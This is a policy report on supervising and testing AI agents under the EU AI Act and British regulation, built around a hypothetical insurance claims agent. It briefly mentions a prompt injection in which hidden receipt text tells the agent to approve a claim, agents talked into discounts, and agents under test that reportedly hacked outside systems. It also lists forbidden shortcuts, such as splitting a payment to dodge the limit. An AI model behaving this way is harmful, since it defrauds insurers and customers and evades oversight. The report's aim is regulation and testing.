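# Supervising and testing agentic AI: the methods, laws and public research regulators need

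## What agentic AI is and how it is supervised today

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal, using tools, with limited human involvement. For example, a chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, while an agent can look up the order, work out that a refund is due and send the money. Firms now use agents to write software and run parts of their business. Much of the law that applies to agents predates them. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that legislators adopted the Act before agents came into wide use. The legislators modelled much of it on EU product safety law, under which the maker checks a product before sale and public authorities check it afterwards.

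### The parts of an agent

The word "agent" has no fixed legal meaning. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes public usage of the term as inconsistent. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, offers a practical test for telling agents from assistants. An agent uses the information it looks up in a loop of planning and acting to complete a task of many steps. Looking things up is not enough to make an assistant an agent, since many assistants can search the web.

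The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for firms from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the parts of an agent. The central part is a model, usually a large language model, which determines what to do next. Instructions in ordinary language set the agent's role and limits. Memory stores information from earlier interactions or outside sources. Tools let the agent act on other systems, such as by writing to a database or making a payment. Permissions determine what the agent may see, use or change, and other controls can require a person's approval before certain steps. Most agents also keep a log.

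IMDA distinguishes between an agent's action-space and its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is its freedom to choose how to reach the goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. Two agents built on the same model can differ greatly in both, so a supervisor learns little about an agent from knowing only its model.

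### A claims agent, from request to payment

Insurers already run systems of this kind. In July 2025 Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia to handle claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents. One plans the work, one guards data security, and others check the customer's cover, the weather, signs of fraud and the amount due. The last agent writes a summary for an employee, who decides on the payment. The agents finish in less than five minutes.

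Now imagine a household insurer in the EU with a slightly bolder system, a single claims agent that may pay up to €500 without asking anyone. The insurer bought it from a software firm, which built it on a general-purpose AI model (a model able to do many kinds of task) from an AI laboratory. One claim might go like this:

1. A customer reports €250 of spoiled food after a power cut and uploads a receipt.
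2. The agent reads the claim and draws up a plan.
3. It queries the policy database, where it has read access only, and finds that the policy covers spoiled food.
4. It queries an outside service, which confirms the power cut.
5. It compares the receipt with earlier claims and finds nothing suspicious.
6. It sets the amount and calls the payment tool, which transfers the money because the sum is under the limit.
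7. It writes to the customer and logs what it did.

The full sequence of steps, tool calls and results is the agent's trajectory. A fault can enter at almost any point. The agent might misread an exclusion in the policy, or the receipt might contain hidden text telling it to approve the claim, an attack known as prompt injection. IMDA calls such risks familiar, because agents inherit them from ordinary software and from language models. The difference with agents is that a misreading at step 3 becomes a payment at step 6 without a person checking it in between.

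Allianz already pays some insurance claims without a human decision. According to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, fully automated processing handled 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025, with uncertain cases going to human experts. That system reads documents and checks fields in a more fixed routine than an agent would follow, so it shows how far insurers will automate payment rather than how well agents do it.

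### How product-style regulation works

Under European product law, legislators set only essential requirements, and engineers work out the technical detail in harmonised standards. Until the mid-1980s, according to *FAQs Support document for the NLF*, a guide from the industry association Orgalim, the legislation itself contained the technical specifications, and legislators had to amend it whenever the technology changed. If a firm follows a harmonised standard, its product is presumed to comply with the law that the standard supports.

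The AI Act extends this scheme to AI. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out. It bans nine practices, including social scoring. The next level is high-risk systems, most of which are classed that way because of their intended use, such as sorting CVs or scoring exams. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Providers can often do this themselves, but some systems need an independent body to assess them.

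After the sale, the provider must collect and review experience from the system's use, and a national market surveillance authority can check the system and demand corrections. A change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment counts as a substantial modification if it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The system then generally needs a new conformity assessment, as the German engineering association VDE explains. Authorities can order a withdrawal, which stops further supply, or a recall, which takes a system out of service where customers already have it. They can also impose fines.

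The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines legal roles by what a firm does. A provider develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. In the example, the laboratory is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system, and the insurer is the deployer. The supervisor is the public authority that checks all three and can act on breaches. Its supervision is separate from human oversight, such as the insurer's own staff reviewing a doubtful payment.

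The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under a separate set of rules, which are strictest for the most capable models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also lets the AI Office inspect premises and demand access to the AI systems it supervises. A firm that refuses can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it does not comply.

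The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), but the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In the amending regulation, legislators said that one reason for the delay was that standards were late. No provider has therefore had to take an agent through the full high-risk procedure, and most arguments about whether agents fit it are based on the text of the law.

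### Three assumptions under strain

Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it enters use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility can be assigned by fixed roles. They consider these assumptions workable for many conventional AI systems but think they can easily fail for agents.

An agent's boundaries are hard to draw because much of it lies outside the product. An assessor at the software firm would see the claims agent's model, instructions and connectors, but what the agent can do to a customer also depends on the insurer's database, the outside service and a payment limit that the insurer sets. Adding a tool for cancelling policies would leave the model unchanged but create a different kind of possible harm. IMDA observes that agents whose main tool is an ordinary computer and browser can do whatever a person could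 do there. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Now Running the Back Office at Insurance Giants* cites a February 2026 warning from the Insurance Information Institute that agents acting across several business functions may not fit validation categories designed for single-purpose models.

A vending machine experiment illustrates how unstable an agent's risk can be. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in its office, and the machine lost money, partly because staff talked the agent into discounts. Results in Anthropic's offices improved substantially with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the same system then went to the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This is an anecdote with trivial stakes, but it exposes a gap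 in the legal trigger for reassessment, which is a substantial modification to the system and does not cover a change in its surroundings. Moving the claims agent to a new group of customers might likewise require no new assessment, leaving the provider's own monitoring to catch any change in risk.

Allianz and Anthropic are jointly developing agents for motor and health insurance claims. An insurer that has an agent developed and puts it into service under its own name legally counts as a provider, and it is also a deployer because it uses the agent. Even where contracts separate these roles, each firm has only part of the relevant knowledge. The laboratory knows the model best and the insurer knows its customers, but Gardhouse and colleagues stress that the model's provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only from a particular combination of tools and setting. If the claims agent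 began rejecting valid claims after a model update, the laboratory could blame the software firm's instructions, the software firm the insurer's data, and the insurer the update.

*Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* (Faroldi, 2026) makes a stronger case against the Act. Its list of assumptions overlaps with the one above: a defined intended purpose, a bounded set of foreseeable misuses and a tractable spread of possible harms. Faroldi argues that all three "fail structurally" for agents. That seems too strong for the claims agent, whose purpose is easy to state and whose payment limit caps the loss on any one claim (though not the number of claims). The argument applies much better to an agent with a browser, a company credit card and instructions to use its own judgement. How badly the assumptions fail depends on the agent's action-space and autonomy, which are both partly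 design choices.

### Whether the rules need to change

In October 2025 the Europe Technology Policy Committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a scientific society for computing, published a policy brief, *Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI*, in which Bellogín, Giudici and colleagues (2025) propose a shift "from static, product-focused regulation to a dynamic governance regime". They argue that the AI Act only partially addresses the risks, since agents can evolve unpredictably, interact with other agents and operate beyond meaningful human control. The accompanying press release, ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025), recommends amending and adding to the Act, and recognising that agents need governance mechanisms and controls while they operate. Jun Pang, a co-author of the brief, reasons in the University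 of Luxembourg's *Agentic AI* (2026) that current rules assume people can understand and manage a system's behaviour after approval, whereas with agents the difficulties start at deployment.

Calling the Act "static" is a little unfair, because it requires providers to monitor their systems and requires a reassessment after a substantial modification. The criticism applies better to regulators' supervision. Firms do most of the continuing work, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the intermittent oversight left to regulators does not equip them to follow agents effectively or to intervene in what they do.

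The Commission takes the opposite view, that agents are not a separate category and that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model "are sufficient to cover AI agents". The bans on harmful manipulation and the transparency rules therefore apply to agents, as do the high-risk requirements where an agent qualifies. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, took the same position in April 2026, according to *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026). However, the Commission calls its thinking preliminary. The July amendment also suggests some uncertainty, because its list of codes for the bodies that carry out independent assessments places "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies that no other code covers.

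Britain has no AI Act, but its regulators argue along similar lines. The DRCF's members agree that agents "do not fall outside existing UK regimes", and that an agent's autonomy does not reduce a firm's responsibility to obey the law. They present their paper as a basis for debate, not as policy. Insurance regulators in 12 US states are piloting a tool for evaluating insurers' AI, including AI that handles claims, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*.

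Much of this disagreement goes away once we separate whether existing law covers agents from whether it is adequate. The Commission and the British regulators are mostly right that it covers them. The claims agent is plainly an AI system, and the insurer using it cannot escape its duties by blaming the software. The ACM committee is concerned with whether those duties address what goes wrong, which a broad definition of an AI system does not settle.

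In 2026, several AI companies reported that models under test had got into real outside systems, which raised doubts about whether the EU's AI Act covers unreleased models. A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU had "everything in place", but Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, found legal experts less sure. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, described the Act to her as "product legislation" centred on placing things on the market, which leaves its application to unreleased models open to interpretation. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office already has the powers it needs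 but lacks political backing, resources and expertise. If he is right, more staff and money would help more than new articles in the law.

### The supervisor's tasks

A supervisor responsible for the claims agent would first have to settle whether the rules cover it and which authority is in charge. Tests would then need to show whether the agent pays the right claims, whether a doctored receipt or another agent can mislead it, and how it behaves with real customers while the regulator watches. Once the agent is in general use, the supervisor needs records of its trajectories and a way to notice when its behaviour drifts. After an incident, the supervisor has to find out what went wrong and, if necessary, have the agent stopped. All of this requires legal powers and people with the skills and equipment to use them. Where no adequate method exists yet, someone also has to fund research to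 develop one.

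## Deciding which agents the rules cover and who supervises them

Suppose a customer complains to a regulator that the claims agent wrongly refused to pay for her spoiled food. Before testing anything, the regulator has to work out whether the agent legally counts as an AI system, whether its use is high-risk, and whether extra duties apply to the model it runs on. It also has to establish first which firm is the provider, which is the deployer, and whether another authority should handle the case.

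The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the most detailed help with the high-risk question. They appeared in May, after the original deadline of 2 February (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but supervisors will probably follow them. *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), a summary for European actuaries, therefore overstates their legal force when it says they "will decide" whether the Act covers pricing models for life and health insurance.

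### One system or several

Under the Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) check each part of this definition and conclude that agents meet all of it. This supports the Commission's view that its existing definitions cover agents.

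It is harder to say how many AI systems a deployment contains, which the law firm Bristows considers the more important question. Allianz's seven-agent claims process, for example, could count as one system or seven if it ran in the EU. For high-risk uses, the count affects how many conformity assessments the provider needs. According to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Operationalising Trust*, the Act gives companies no guidance on drawing the boundary, so each must use its own judgement. In one of the institute's hypothetical examples, a software vendor has three language-model systems that pass marketing copy to each other, and it documents each one as a separate AI system.

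The Commission's draft would limit this freedom. It would treat linked components as one system for high-risk classification when they jointly have a material influence on a decision about a person, and it explicitly includes agents that coordinate their actions. Otherwise a provider could escape the rules by splitting a sensitive task into harmless-looking parts. A component stays outside the system only if it is separable and does not feed the decision. Allianz's weather-checking agent would be included, since the decision on a claim for a power cut depends partly on its answer. Authorities and providers would still have to set the boundaries case by case, by describing the components, their objectives and their connections to other systems.

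### The high-risk test

AI can fall into the high-risk category in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under product law. It can also have a use on the closed list in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas. That list includes private insurance only for "risk assessment and pricing" of individuals in life and health insurance.

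The claims agent falls outside this entry both because it handles household insurance and because it handles claims. The Commission reads the entry as excluding even health insurance claims, because checking whether a claim is valid, or how much to pay, differs from assessing a customer's risk. It concedes that the outcome may affect the customer's enjoyment of the insurance. So an agent that refuses to pay for an operation is not high-risk, even though one that sets a health insurance premium is. This distinction is hard to justify by the size of the possible harm, but it follows from the wording of the list.

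The result changes if the money is public. A system that a public authority uses to look for signs of fraud in sickness benefit applications is high-risk, even if it only flags cases for a human to examine. The claims agent does much the same work when it compares a receipt with earlier claims.

Human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the list. An insurer therefore could not take a health-pricing agent out of the high-risk category just by having an employee approve each price. There is an exemption for a listed system that meets one of four conditions:

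- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of finished human work;
- it detects departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

In the Commission's examples, a tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits officer can qualify for the exemption, but a chatbot that answers the officer's legal questions about a particular applicant cannot. Systems that profile people cannot qualify either, nor can components of linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose. Few agents that plan and act are likely to meet these conditions. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but it must document its reasoning and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment.

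Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most of the Act's substantive obligations do not apply to systems outside the high-risk category. The transparency rules still apply to the claims agent because it deals directly with customers, and data protection law also applies.

### The model and the firms' roles

The laboratory's model is subject to its own rules, whatever the agent does. All providers of general-purpose models must supply technical documentation, comply with copyright law and summarise their training data. Models with "systemic risk" carry further duties, including adversarial testing and incident reporting. According to Nannini and colleagues, these are models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and any others that the European Commission designates. The Commission says that a model's autonomy and tool use can determine whether it is designated. A model's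 capacity to act as an agent can therefore change its legal status, whereas the high-risk test depends only on the agent's purpose.

The software firm could also become a provider of the model if it retrained the model heavily. Nannini and colleagues cite a Commission guideline that sets the threshold at one-third of the computing power used in the original training. Writing instructions and connecting tools would fall far below that threshold.

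The insurer starts as a deployer, but it can take on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The last is the easiest to do by accident. If the insurer began using the claims agent to set health insurance premiums, it would become responsible for the conformity assessment of a system it did not build, possibly without the documents it would need.

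### Giving the claims agent a new job

Small changes to the claims agent can alter the answer, as this table shows for the Commission's draft.

| Change | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It also handles health insurance claims | No | Claims management is not risk assessment or pricing |
| It sets household insurance premiums | No | Only life and health insurance are on the list |
| It sets health insurance premiums | Yes | Pricing of health insurance is on the list |
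| It checks benefit claims for a public authority | Yes | Eligibility for essential public benefits is on the list |
| It can cancel health policies after suspicious claims | Unclear | It may be assessing the customer as well as the claim |
| It gets a browser and takes on any office task | Unclear | The answer depends on how the provider presents it |

The case of the cancelled policies is difficult because the Commission defines risk assessment as evaluating a person's risk profile to decide, among other things, whether to revoke cover. An agent that rejects a false receipt is managing a claim. If it then cancels the policy because the customer seems untrustworthy, it has arguably evaluated the person. This part of the list, unlike the part on credit scoring, has no exception for fraud detection, so calling the new tool a fraud control would not by itself exempt it. A fraud feature falls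 outside this part of the list only if it counts as a separate system, which again depends on where the system's boundaries are drawn.

Nannini and colleagues similarly sort agents in general into nine deployment categories. They argue that an agent's legal treatment depends on the domain it works in, the kinds of external action it takes and whose rights those actions affect.

| Category | Typical action | Main consequence in the mapping |
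|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Processes a refund | Transparency rules; high-risk if part of credit or insurance decisions |
| Recruitment | Ranks candidates | High-risk |
| Coding | Writes and deploys software | Transparency rules; cybersecurity law if the code goes into digital products |
| Finance and accounting | Checks an invoice and triggers payment | Data protection law; high-risk if it evaluates creditworthiness |
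| Sales and marketing | Writes and sends outreach | Transparency rules, including marking of AI-generated content |
| Research | Searches and summarises documents | Lower risk unless the results feed high-risk decisions |
| IT operations | Restarts or repairs services | High-risk if it manages critical infrastructure |
| Healthcare | Suggests diagnoses | High-risk as a medical device |
| Personal assistant | Answers email and books travel | Transparency rules and data protection law |

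The claims agent fits partly under customer service and partly under finance. The mapping dates from April 2026, a month before the Commission's draft. Its entry for insurance decisions now looks too broad, because the draft leaves out claims management and all insurance except life and health (including accident and long-term care cover). The categories are still useful for a first sorting, but for a closer look the paper recommends that providers keep a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A supervisor would do well to ask for that inventory at the start, because a provider's description of its technology reveals little about which rules apply.

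### Agents sold for any purpose

Classification by intended purpose works for the claims agent because its purpose fits in a single sentence. Legally, the intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, as its instructions, sales material and technical documentation describe it. The provider of a general office agent may have no particular use in mind. A customer could ask the agent to book a trip and later to rank job applicants, and only the second task is on the high-risk list. The agent might also rank applicants unprompted, as one step in clearing a manager's inbox. But the provider has to classify the agent before it goes on sale.

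The European Commission proposes to resolve this by looking at how the provider presents the system. If the provider markets it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not help if the provider's advertising promotes it.

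Taken literally, this would make many general-purpose agents high-risk by default. According to Nannini and colleagues, firms that sell agent platforms must then either exclude uses such as employment and credit, both by contract and by technical means, or design the whole platform for the strictest rules that might foreseeably apply. Exclusion is much cheaper, so most firms will probably choose it. The burden then passes to any customer who ignores the exclusion. The supervisor will have paperwork that describes a low-risk product, and can learn only from records of what the agent did whether anyone uses it to rank job applicants.

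Companies had trouble with classification before agents became common. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute examined 106 uses of AI in companies and could not clearly classify about 40 per cent of them. Legislators had not yet agreed the final text of the Act, so that figure is not an estimate for today's agents. The Commission's worked examples have since cleared up some of the doubt, as with insurance claims. More recent evidence on general-purpose agents comes from legal analysis rather than a count, and suggests that they are still hard to classify. In its later paper, the appliedAI Institute for Europe found no standard criteria for deciding when a system serves "a variety of purposes", the legal test for a general-purpose AI system.

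### National authorities and the AI Office

Once the supervisor has classified the agent, it has to check whether it has authority over the case. According to Digital Policy Alert, the AI Office has had exclusive competence over certain AI systems, as well as general-purpose models, since 2 August 2026. The new rules, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, cover systems whose developer also developed the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. They also cover AI systems that are part of, or themselves qualify as, very large online platforms or search engines.

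National authorities remain responsible for all other systems and for some that the first rule would otherwise cover, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems provided by financial institutions. The last exception refers to Article 74(6) of the Act, under which financial supervisors oversee high-risk systems that financial firms use directly in their services.

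The AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the claims agent, because the laboratory and the software firm are separate companies. Since the agent is not high-risk, the national authority would normally be the country's general market surveillance authority for AI rather than the insurance supervisor that already knows the insurer. If the laboratory sold its own claims agent, the AI Office would supervise the laboratory, but the insurer would stay under national supervision because the Office can supervise deployers only when they belong to the provider's group. A single disputed claim could then involve two supervisors. A joint project like that of Allianz and Anthropic would be even harder to assign to a supervisor, because the rule depends on who developed the system.

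A national authority that suspects a breach in a system that the AI Office supervises can send the Office a reasoned request to investigate. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. That is slow for an agent that settles claims in minutes, and it supports Gardhouse and colleagues' concern that dividing authority could delay intervention.

Under the new Article 75a, the Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority. It can use them on its own initiative or after a complaint, even before opening a formal investigation. It can request information, which a firm may decline to give, or require it by a decision backed by fines. During inspections, its officials can copy records, question staff and seal premises. If national law requires a court's permission, the judge may check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not review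 whether the inspection is necessary. National authorities can investigate for the Office in their own territory, and the Office must notify them before it restricts or withdraws a system on their market.

### Several regulators for one agent in Britain

Since each British regulator applies its existing law to agents, several can be responsible for the same agent. Ashurst's *DRCF*, a law firm's briefing on the British regulators' joint paper, gives the example of a payment agent that commits fraud using personal data within a digital service such as a streaming platform. This could involve the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (for data protection), Ofcom (for online safety) and the Competition and Markets Authority (for consumer protection). The claims agent handles insurance and personal data, so it would concern at least the first two.

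An agent can also bring its provider under rules written for a different kind of business. Under the Online Safety Act, an agent that gathers information from several websites and presents it to the user might count as a search engine, or as containing one. Its provider would then have to assess and reduce the risk of users coming across illegal content or content harmful to children. Ashurst lists product comparison agents, research assistants and switching services among the agents that might count. The claims agent probably doesn't, because it consults only one outside service, about power cuts, and uses the answer itself. It might count if it were given a tool that searched the web for replacement fridges and showed the customer the results.

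The British paper also ranks agents on five levels: tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. The last two are still largely theoretical. The claims agent would be an operator, like the paper's example of an agent that processes expense claims and triggers payments. The levels have no legal force, but the regulators expect the legal questions to grow with autonomy, a factor the EU's high-risk test leaves out. The scale gives a more sensible result for the claims agent than the EU test does, because it draws attention to payments that nobody checks. It does not determine which regulator should act first, and Ashurst warns that firms could face inconsistent expectations from regulators whose responsibilities overlap.

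## Testing whether an agent does its task reliably

Once the supervisor knows which rules apply to the claims agent, it needs evidence that the agent pays valid claims, refuses invalid ones and does no damage in the process. Watching the agent settle one claim correctly is weak evidence, because it may handle the same claim differently the next day. Most of what researchers know about this problem comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method.

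### Building a test for the claims agent

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for a sound test. Task validity means that an agent succeeds if and only if it has the ability the tester wants to measure. Outcome validity means that the scoring records a success if and only if the agent completed the task. A test of the claims agent would lack task validity if the practice database contained a field with the approved amount, since the agent could copy it. It would lack outcome validity if the scoring was based only on the letter to the customer and not on whether the money had moved.

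The tester could start with the insurer's past claims, in roughly the proportions the insurer receives them, and then add rare and difficult ones. Ordinary and difficult claims need separate scores, because if 95 per cent of the test claims are ordinary, an agent that mishandles every difficult one can still score 95 per cent.

The test should run the complete agent, with the insurer's instructions, permissions and payment limit, on a copy of the policy database and with a payment tool that moves no money. Testing the model alone can give misleading results. The American consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other models matched it once they had a cheap harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps.

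Imitation tools also have to behave like the real ones. In a 2025 joint testing exercise run by a network of public AI institutes, testers built an imitation of the search tool on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but left out some of GitHub's usual search syntax. Agents often used that syntax anyway (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

Before the first run, the tester writes down what counts as success and what the agent must not do on the way there. For the claims agent, with its €500 limit, a few entries might look like this:

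| Test claim | Correct result | Forbidden on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claim for €250 | One payment of €250 to the policyholder | Opening other customers' files |
| The same receipt, sent twice | One payment, then a refusal or referral | Deleting the earlier claim |
| Valid claim for €700 | Referral to an employee | Splitting the sum into two payments under the limit |
| Power-cut service does not respond | A retry, then referral | Assuming that the power cut happened |
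| Policy excludes the food | Refusal with the right reason | Editing the policy record |

An agent that reads a neighbour's file and then pays the right amount has the same outcome as one that does the job properly, so the tester has to score the steps the agent took (its trajectory) as well as the outcome. Ordinary code can check the factual parts, such as which records the agent opened, how many payments it made and what it changed in the database. Matters of judgement, such as whether the agent should have asked for a clearer receipt, need a human grader or a second model as a judge.

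Judge models are cheap to run, but they make a lot of mistakes. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two of them disagreed with human graders on about 23 and 28 per cent of trajectories on average. (AISI, the AI Security Institute, is a British government research body that led part of the exercise.) The judges were usually too lenient. For example, some agents started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question, which the humans marked as a failure but some judges let pass. A judge that is wrong about one run in five cannot confirm that an agent fails on fewer than one in a thousand, however many runs it grades.

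Seah and colleagues also advise recording the agent's reasoning, because it can reveal unsafe thinking behind a harmless result. Reviewers can use it to decide where to look. But Gardhouse and colleagues cite research showing that a model's explanation may not reflect the reasoning that shaped its behaviour, so the recorded actions are better evidence.

### Tasks with no single right answer

If the insurer had its agent set health insurance premiums, the agent would be high-risk under the AI Act. Article 15 would then require it to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider would have to declare the agent's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use.

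An accuracy score is the share of answers that are correct, so it works only where a correct answer exists. For most spoiled-food claims, the wording of the policy determines the correct answer. Gardhouse and colleagues give an example where nothing determines it, an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance while balancing efficiency, equity and local priorities. Two experienced housing officers could rank the same applicants differently, both with good reasons. An accuracy score would then measure how often the agent agreed with whichever officer wrote the answer key. The Act's consistency requirement does not help much, since testers usually measure consistency as the variation in accuracy or robustness over time.

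The tester can still check that the agent never gives a home to someone ineligible, skips a legal priority or lets an applicant's surname affect the decision, and can report a pass rate for each rule. The tester can also change an irrelevant detail and see whether the ranking changes. Where these checks don't settle whether a decision is good, several officers can grade it without knowing who made it. The report should then state how often the officers disagree with each other as well as with the agent, because 20 per cent disagreement with the agent means little if the officers disagree among themselves just as often.

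Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, want the harmonised standards to specify how accuracy, consistency and robustness apply to open-ended tasks. Standards seem the right place for this because Article 15 does not prescribe a metric, so a standard could include checks like these without a change to the law.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the claims agent handles a given claim correctly 90 per cent of the time. The probability that it is right in all eight of eight independent runs is 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or 43 per cent. Researchers call the probability that all k runs succeed pass^k. A similarly named measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, which here is almost exactly 100 per cent. Pass^k suits the claims agent because an insurer's customers need it to be right every time. A supervisor worried about hacking would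 use pass@k, since an attacker needs only one success.

The 90 per cent figure can also describe two different agents. The first always fails on the same tenth of claims, such as those with handwritten receipts, and never on the others. The second fails at random on one run in ten, whatever the claim. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish such agents with a measure of outcome consistency. They take the success rate p on each task, calculate (2p − 1)<sup>2</sup> and average the results over all tasks. The first agent scores 1, while the second scores about 0.64 over many runs. The insurer could make the first agent safe by sending handwritten receipts to an employee, but it cannot do the same for the second because it cannot predict which runs will fail.

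For payments, a supervisor would probably want a failure rate far below one in ten. Say the target is 1 in 1,000. An agent that failed at exactly that rate would have a probability of 0.999<sup>n</sup> of completing n independent runs without a failure, which first drops below 5 per cent at n = 2,995. So if an agent completes 2,995 runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 runs. When no run fails, the upper limit on the failure rate at that confidence level is about three divided by the number of runs.

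| Failure rate to rule out | Clean independent runs needed | Cost at $5 a run | Cost at $168 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | $145 | $4,872 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $1,495 | $50,232 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $14,975 | $503,160 |

The $5 is an assumed price for a short office task. The $168 is the cost of a typical run in AISI's cyber range test, described below, in which the agent worked for many hours. Neither figure includes the cost of human grading. A single failure spoils the result, and a tester who wants to allow for one needs about 4,740 runs.

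These figures assume that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. Running 300 test claims ten times each gives less information than running 3,000 different claims, because an agent that misreads an exclusion once will probably misread it again on the next attempt. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7 and the 2,995 runs count as about 809. Even without a single failure, they would only rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 270.

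More repeats would not help much. At that correlation, five runs of one claim give as much information as 2.3 independent runs, ten give as much as 2.7, and no number gives more than 3.4. In the joint exercise, the uncertainty in success rates also fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. A fixed budget is therefore better spent on running many different claims once and repeating only a sample of them to measure consistency. Even different claims can share a weakness, such as receipts in one language, so a supervisor should ask how the provider chose them. It should also ask for the margin of error and the number of tasks, runs and failures, since a percentage alone doesn't show these.

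### Capable agents that remain erratic

Rabanser and colleagues ran the largest reliability comparison discussed here, on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated customers and issues refunds or changes bookings, which is close to the claims agent's work. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files.

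Twelve metrics cover four qualities:

- consistency, or whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task;
- robustness, or whether it copes with changed conditions;
- predictability, or whether its confidence is a good guide to its success;
- safety, which here means how often it breaks the rules and how much harm follows.

The researchers ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent, changed data formats and asked each agent how confident it was.

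Over the two years the models became much more accurate, but their reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents' stated confidence came closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA they got no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. An insurer would need agents to do this in order to send doubtful claims to a person.

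The robustness results suggest that the AI Act emphasises the part of robustness that agents already handle best. Most models coped well with failing tools and altered data formats, but many still had trouble when the same instruction was worded differently. Gardhouse and colleagues note that Article 15 treats robustness mainly as resilience to technical faults, to be achieved with backups and fail-safe mechanisms. The tests covered only some of the faults that agents meet in practice, but a supervisor should certainly ask for tests with reworded instructions too.

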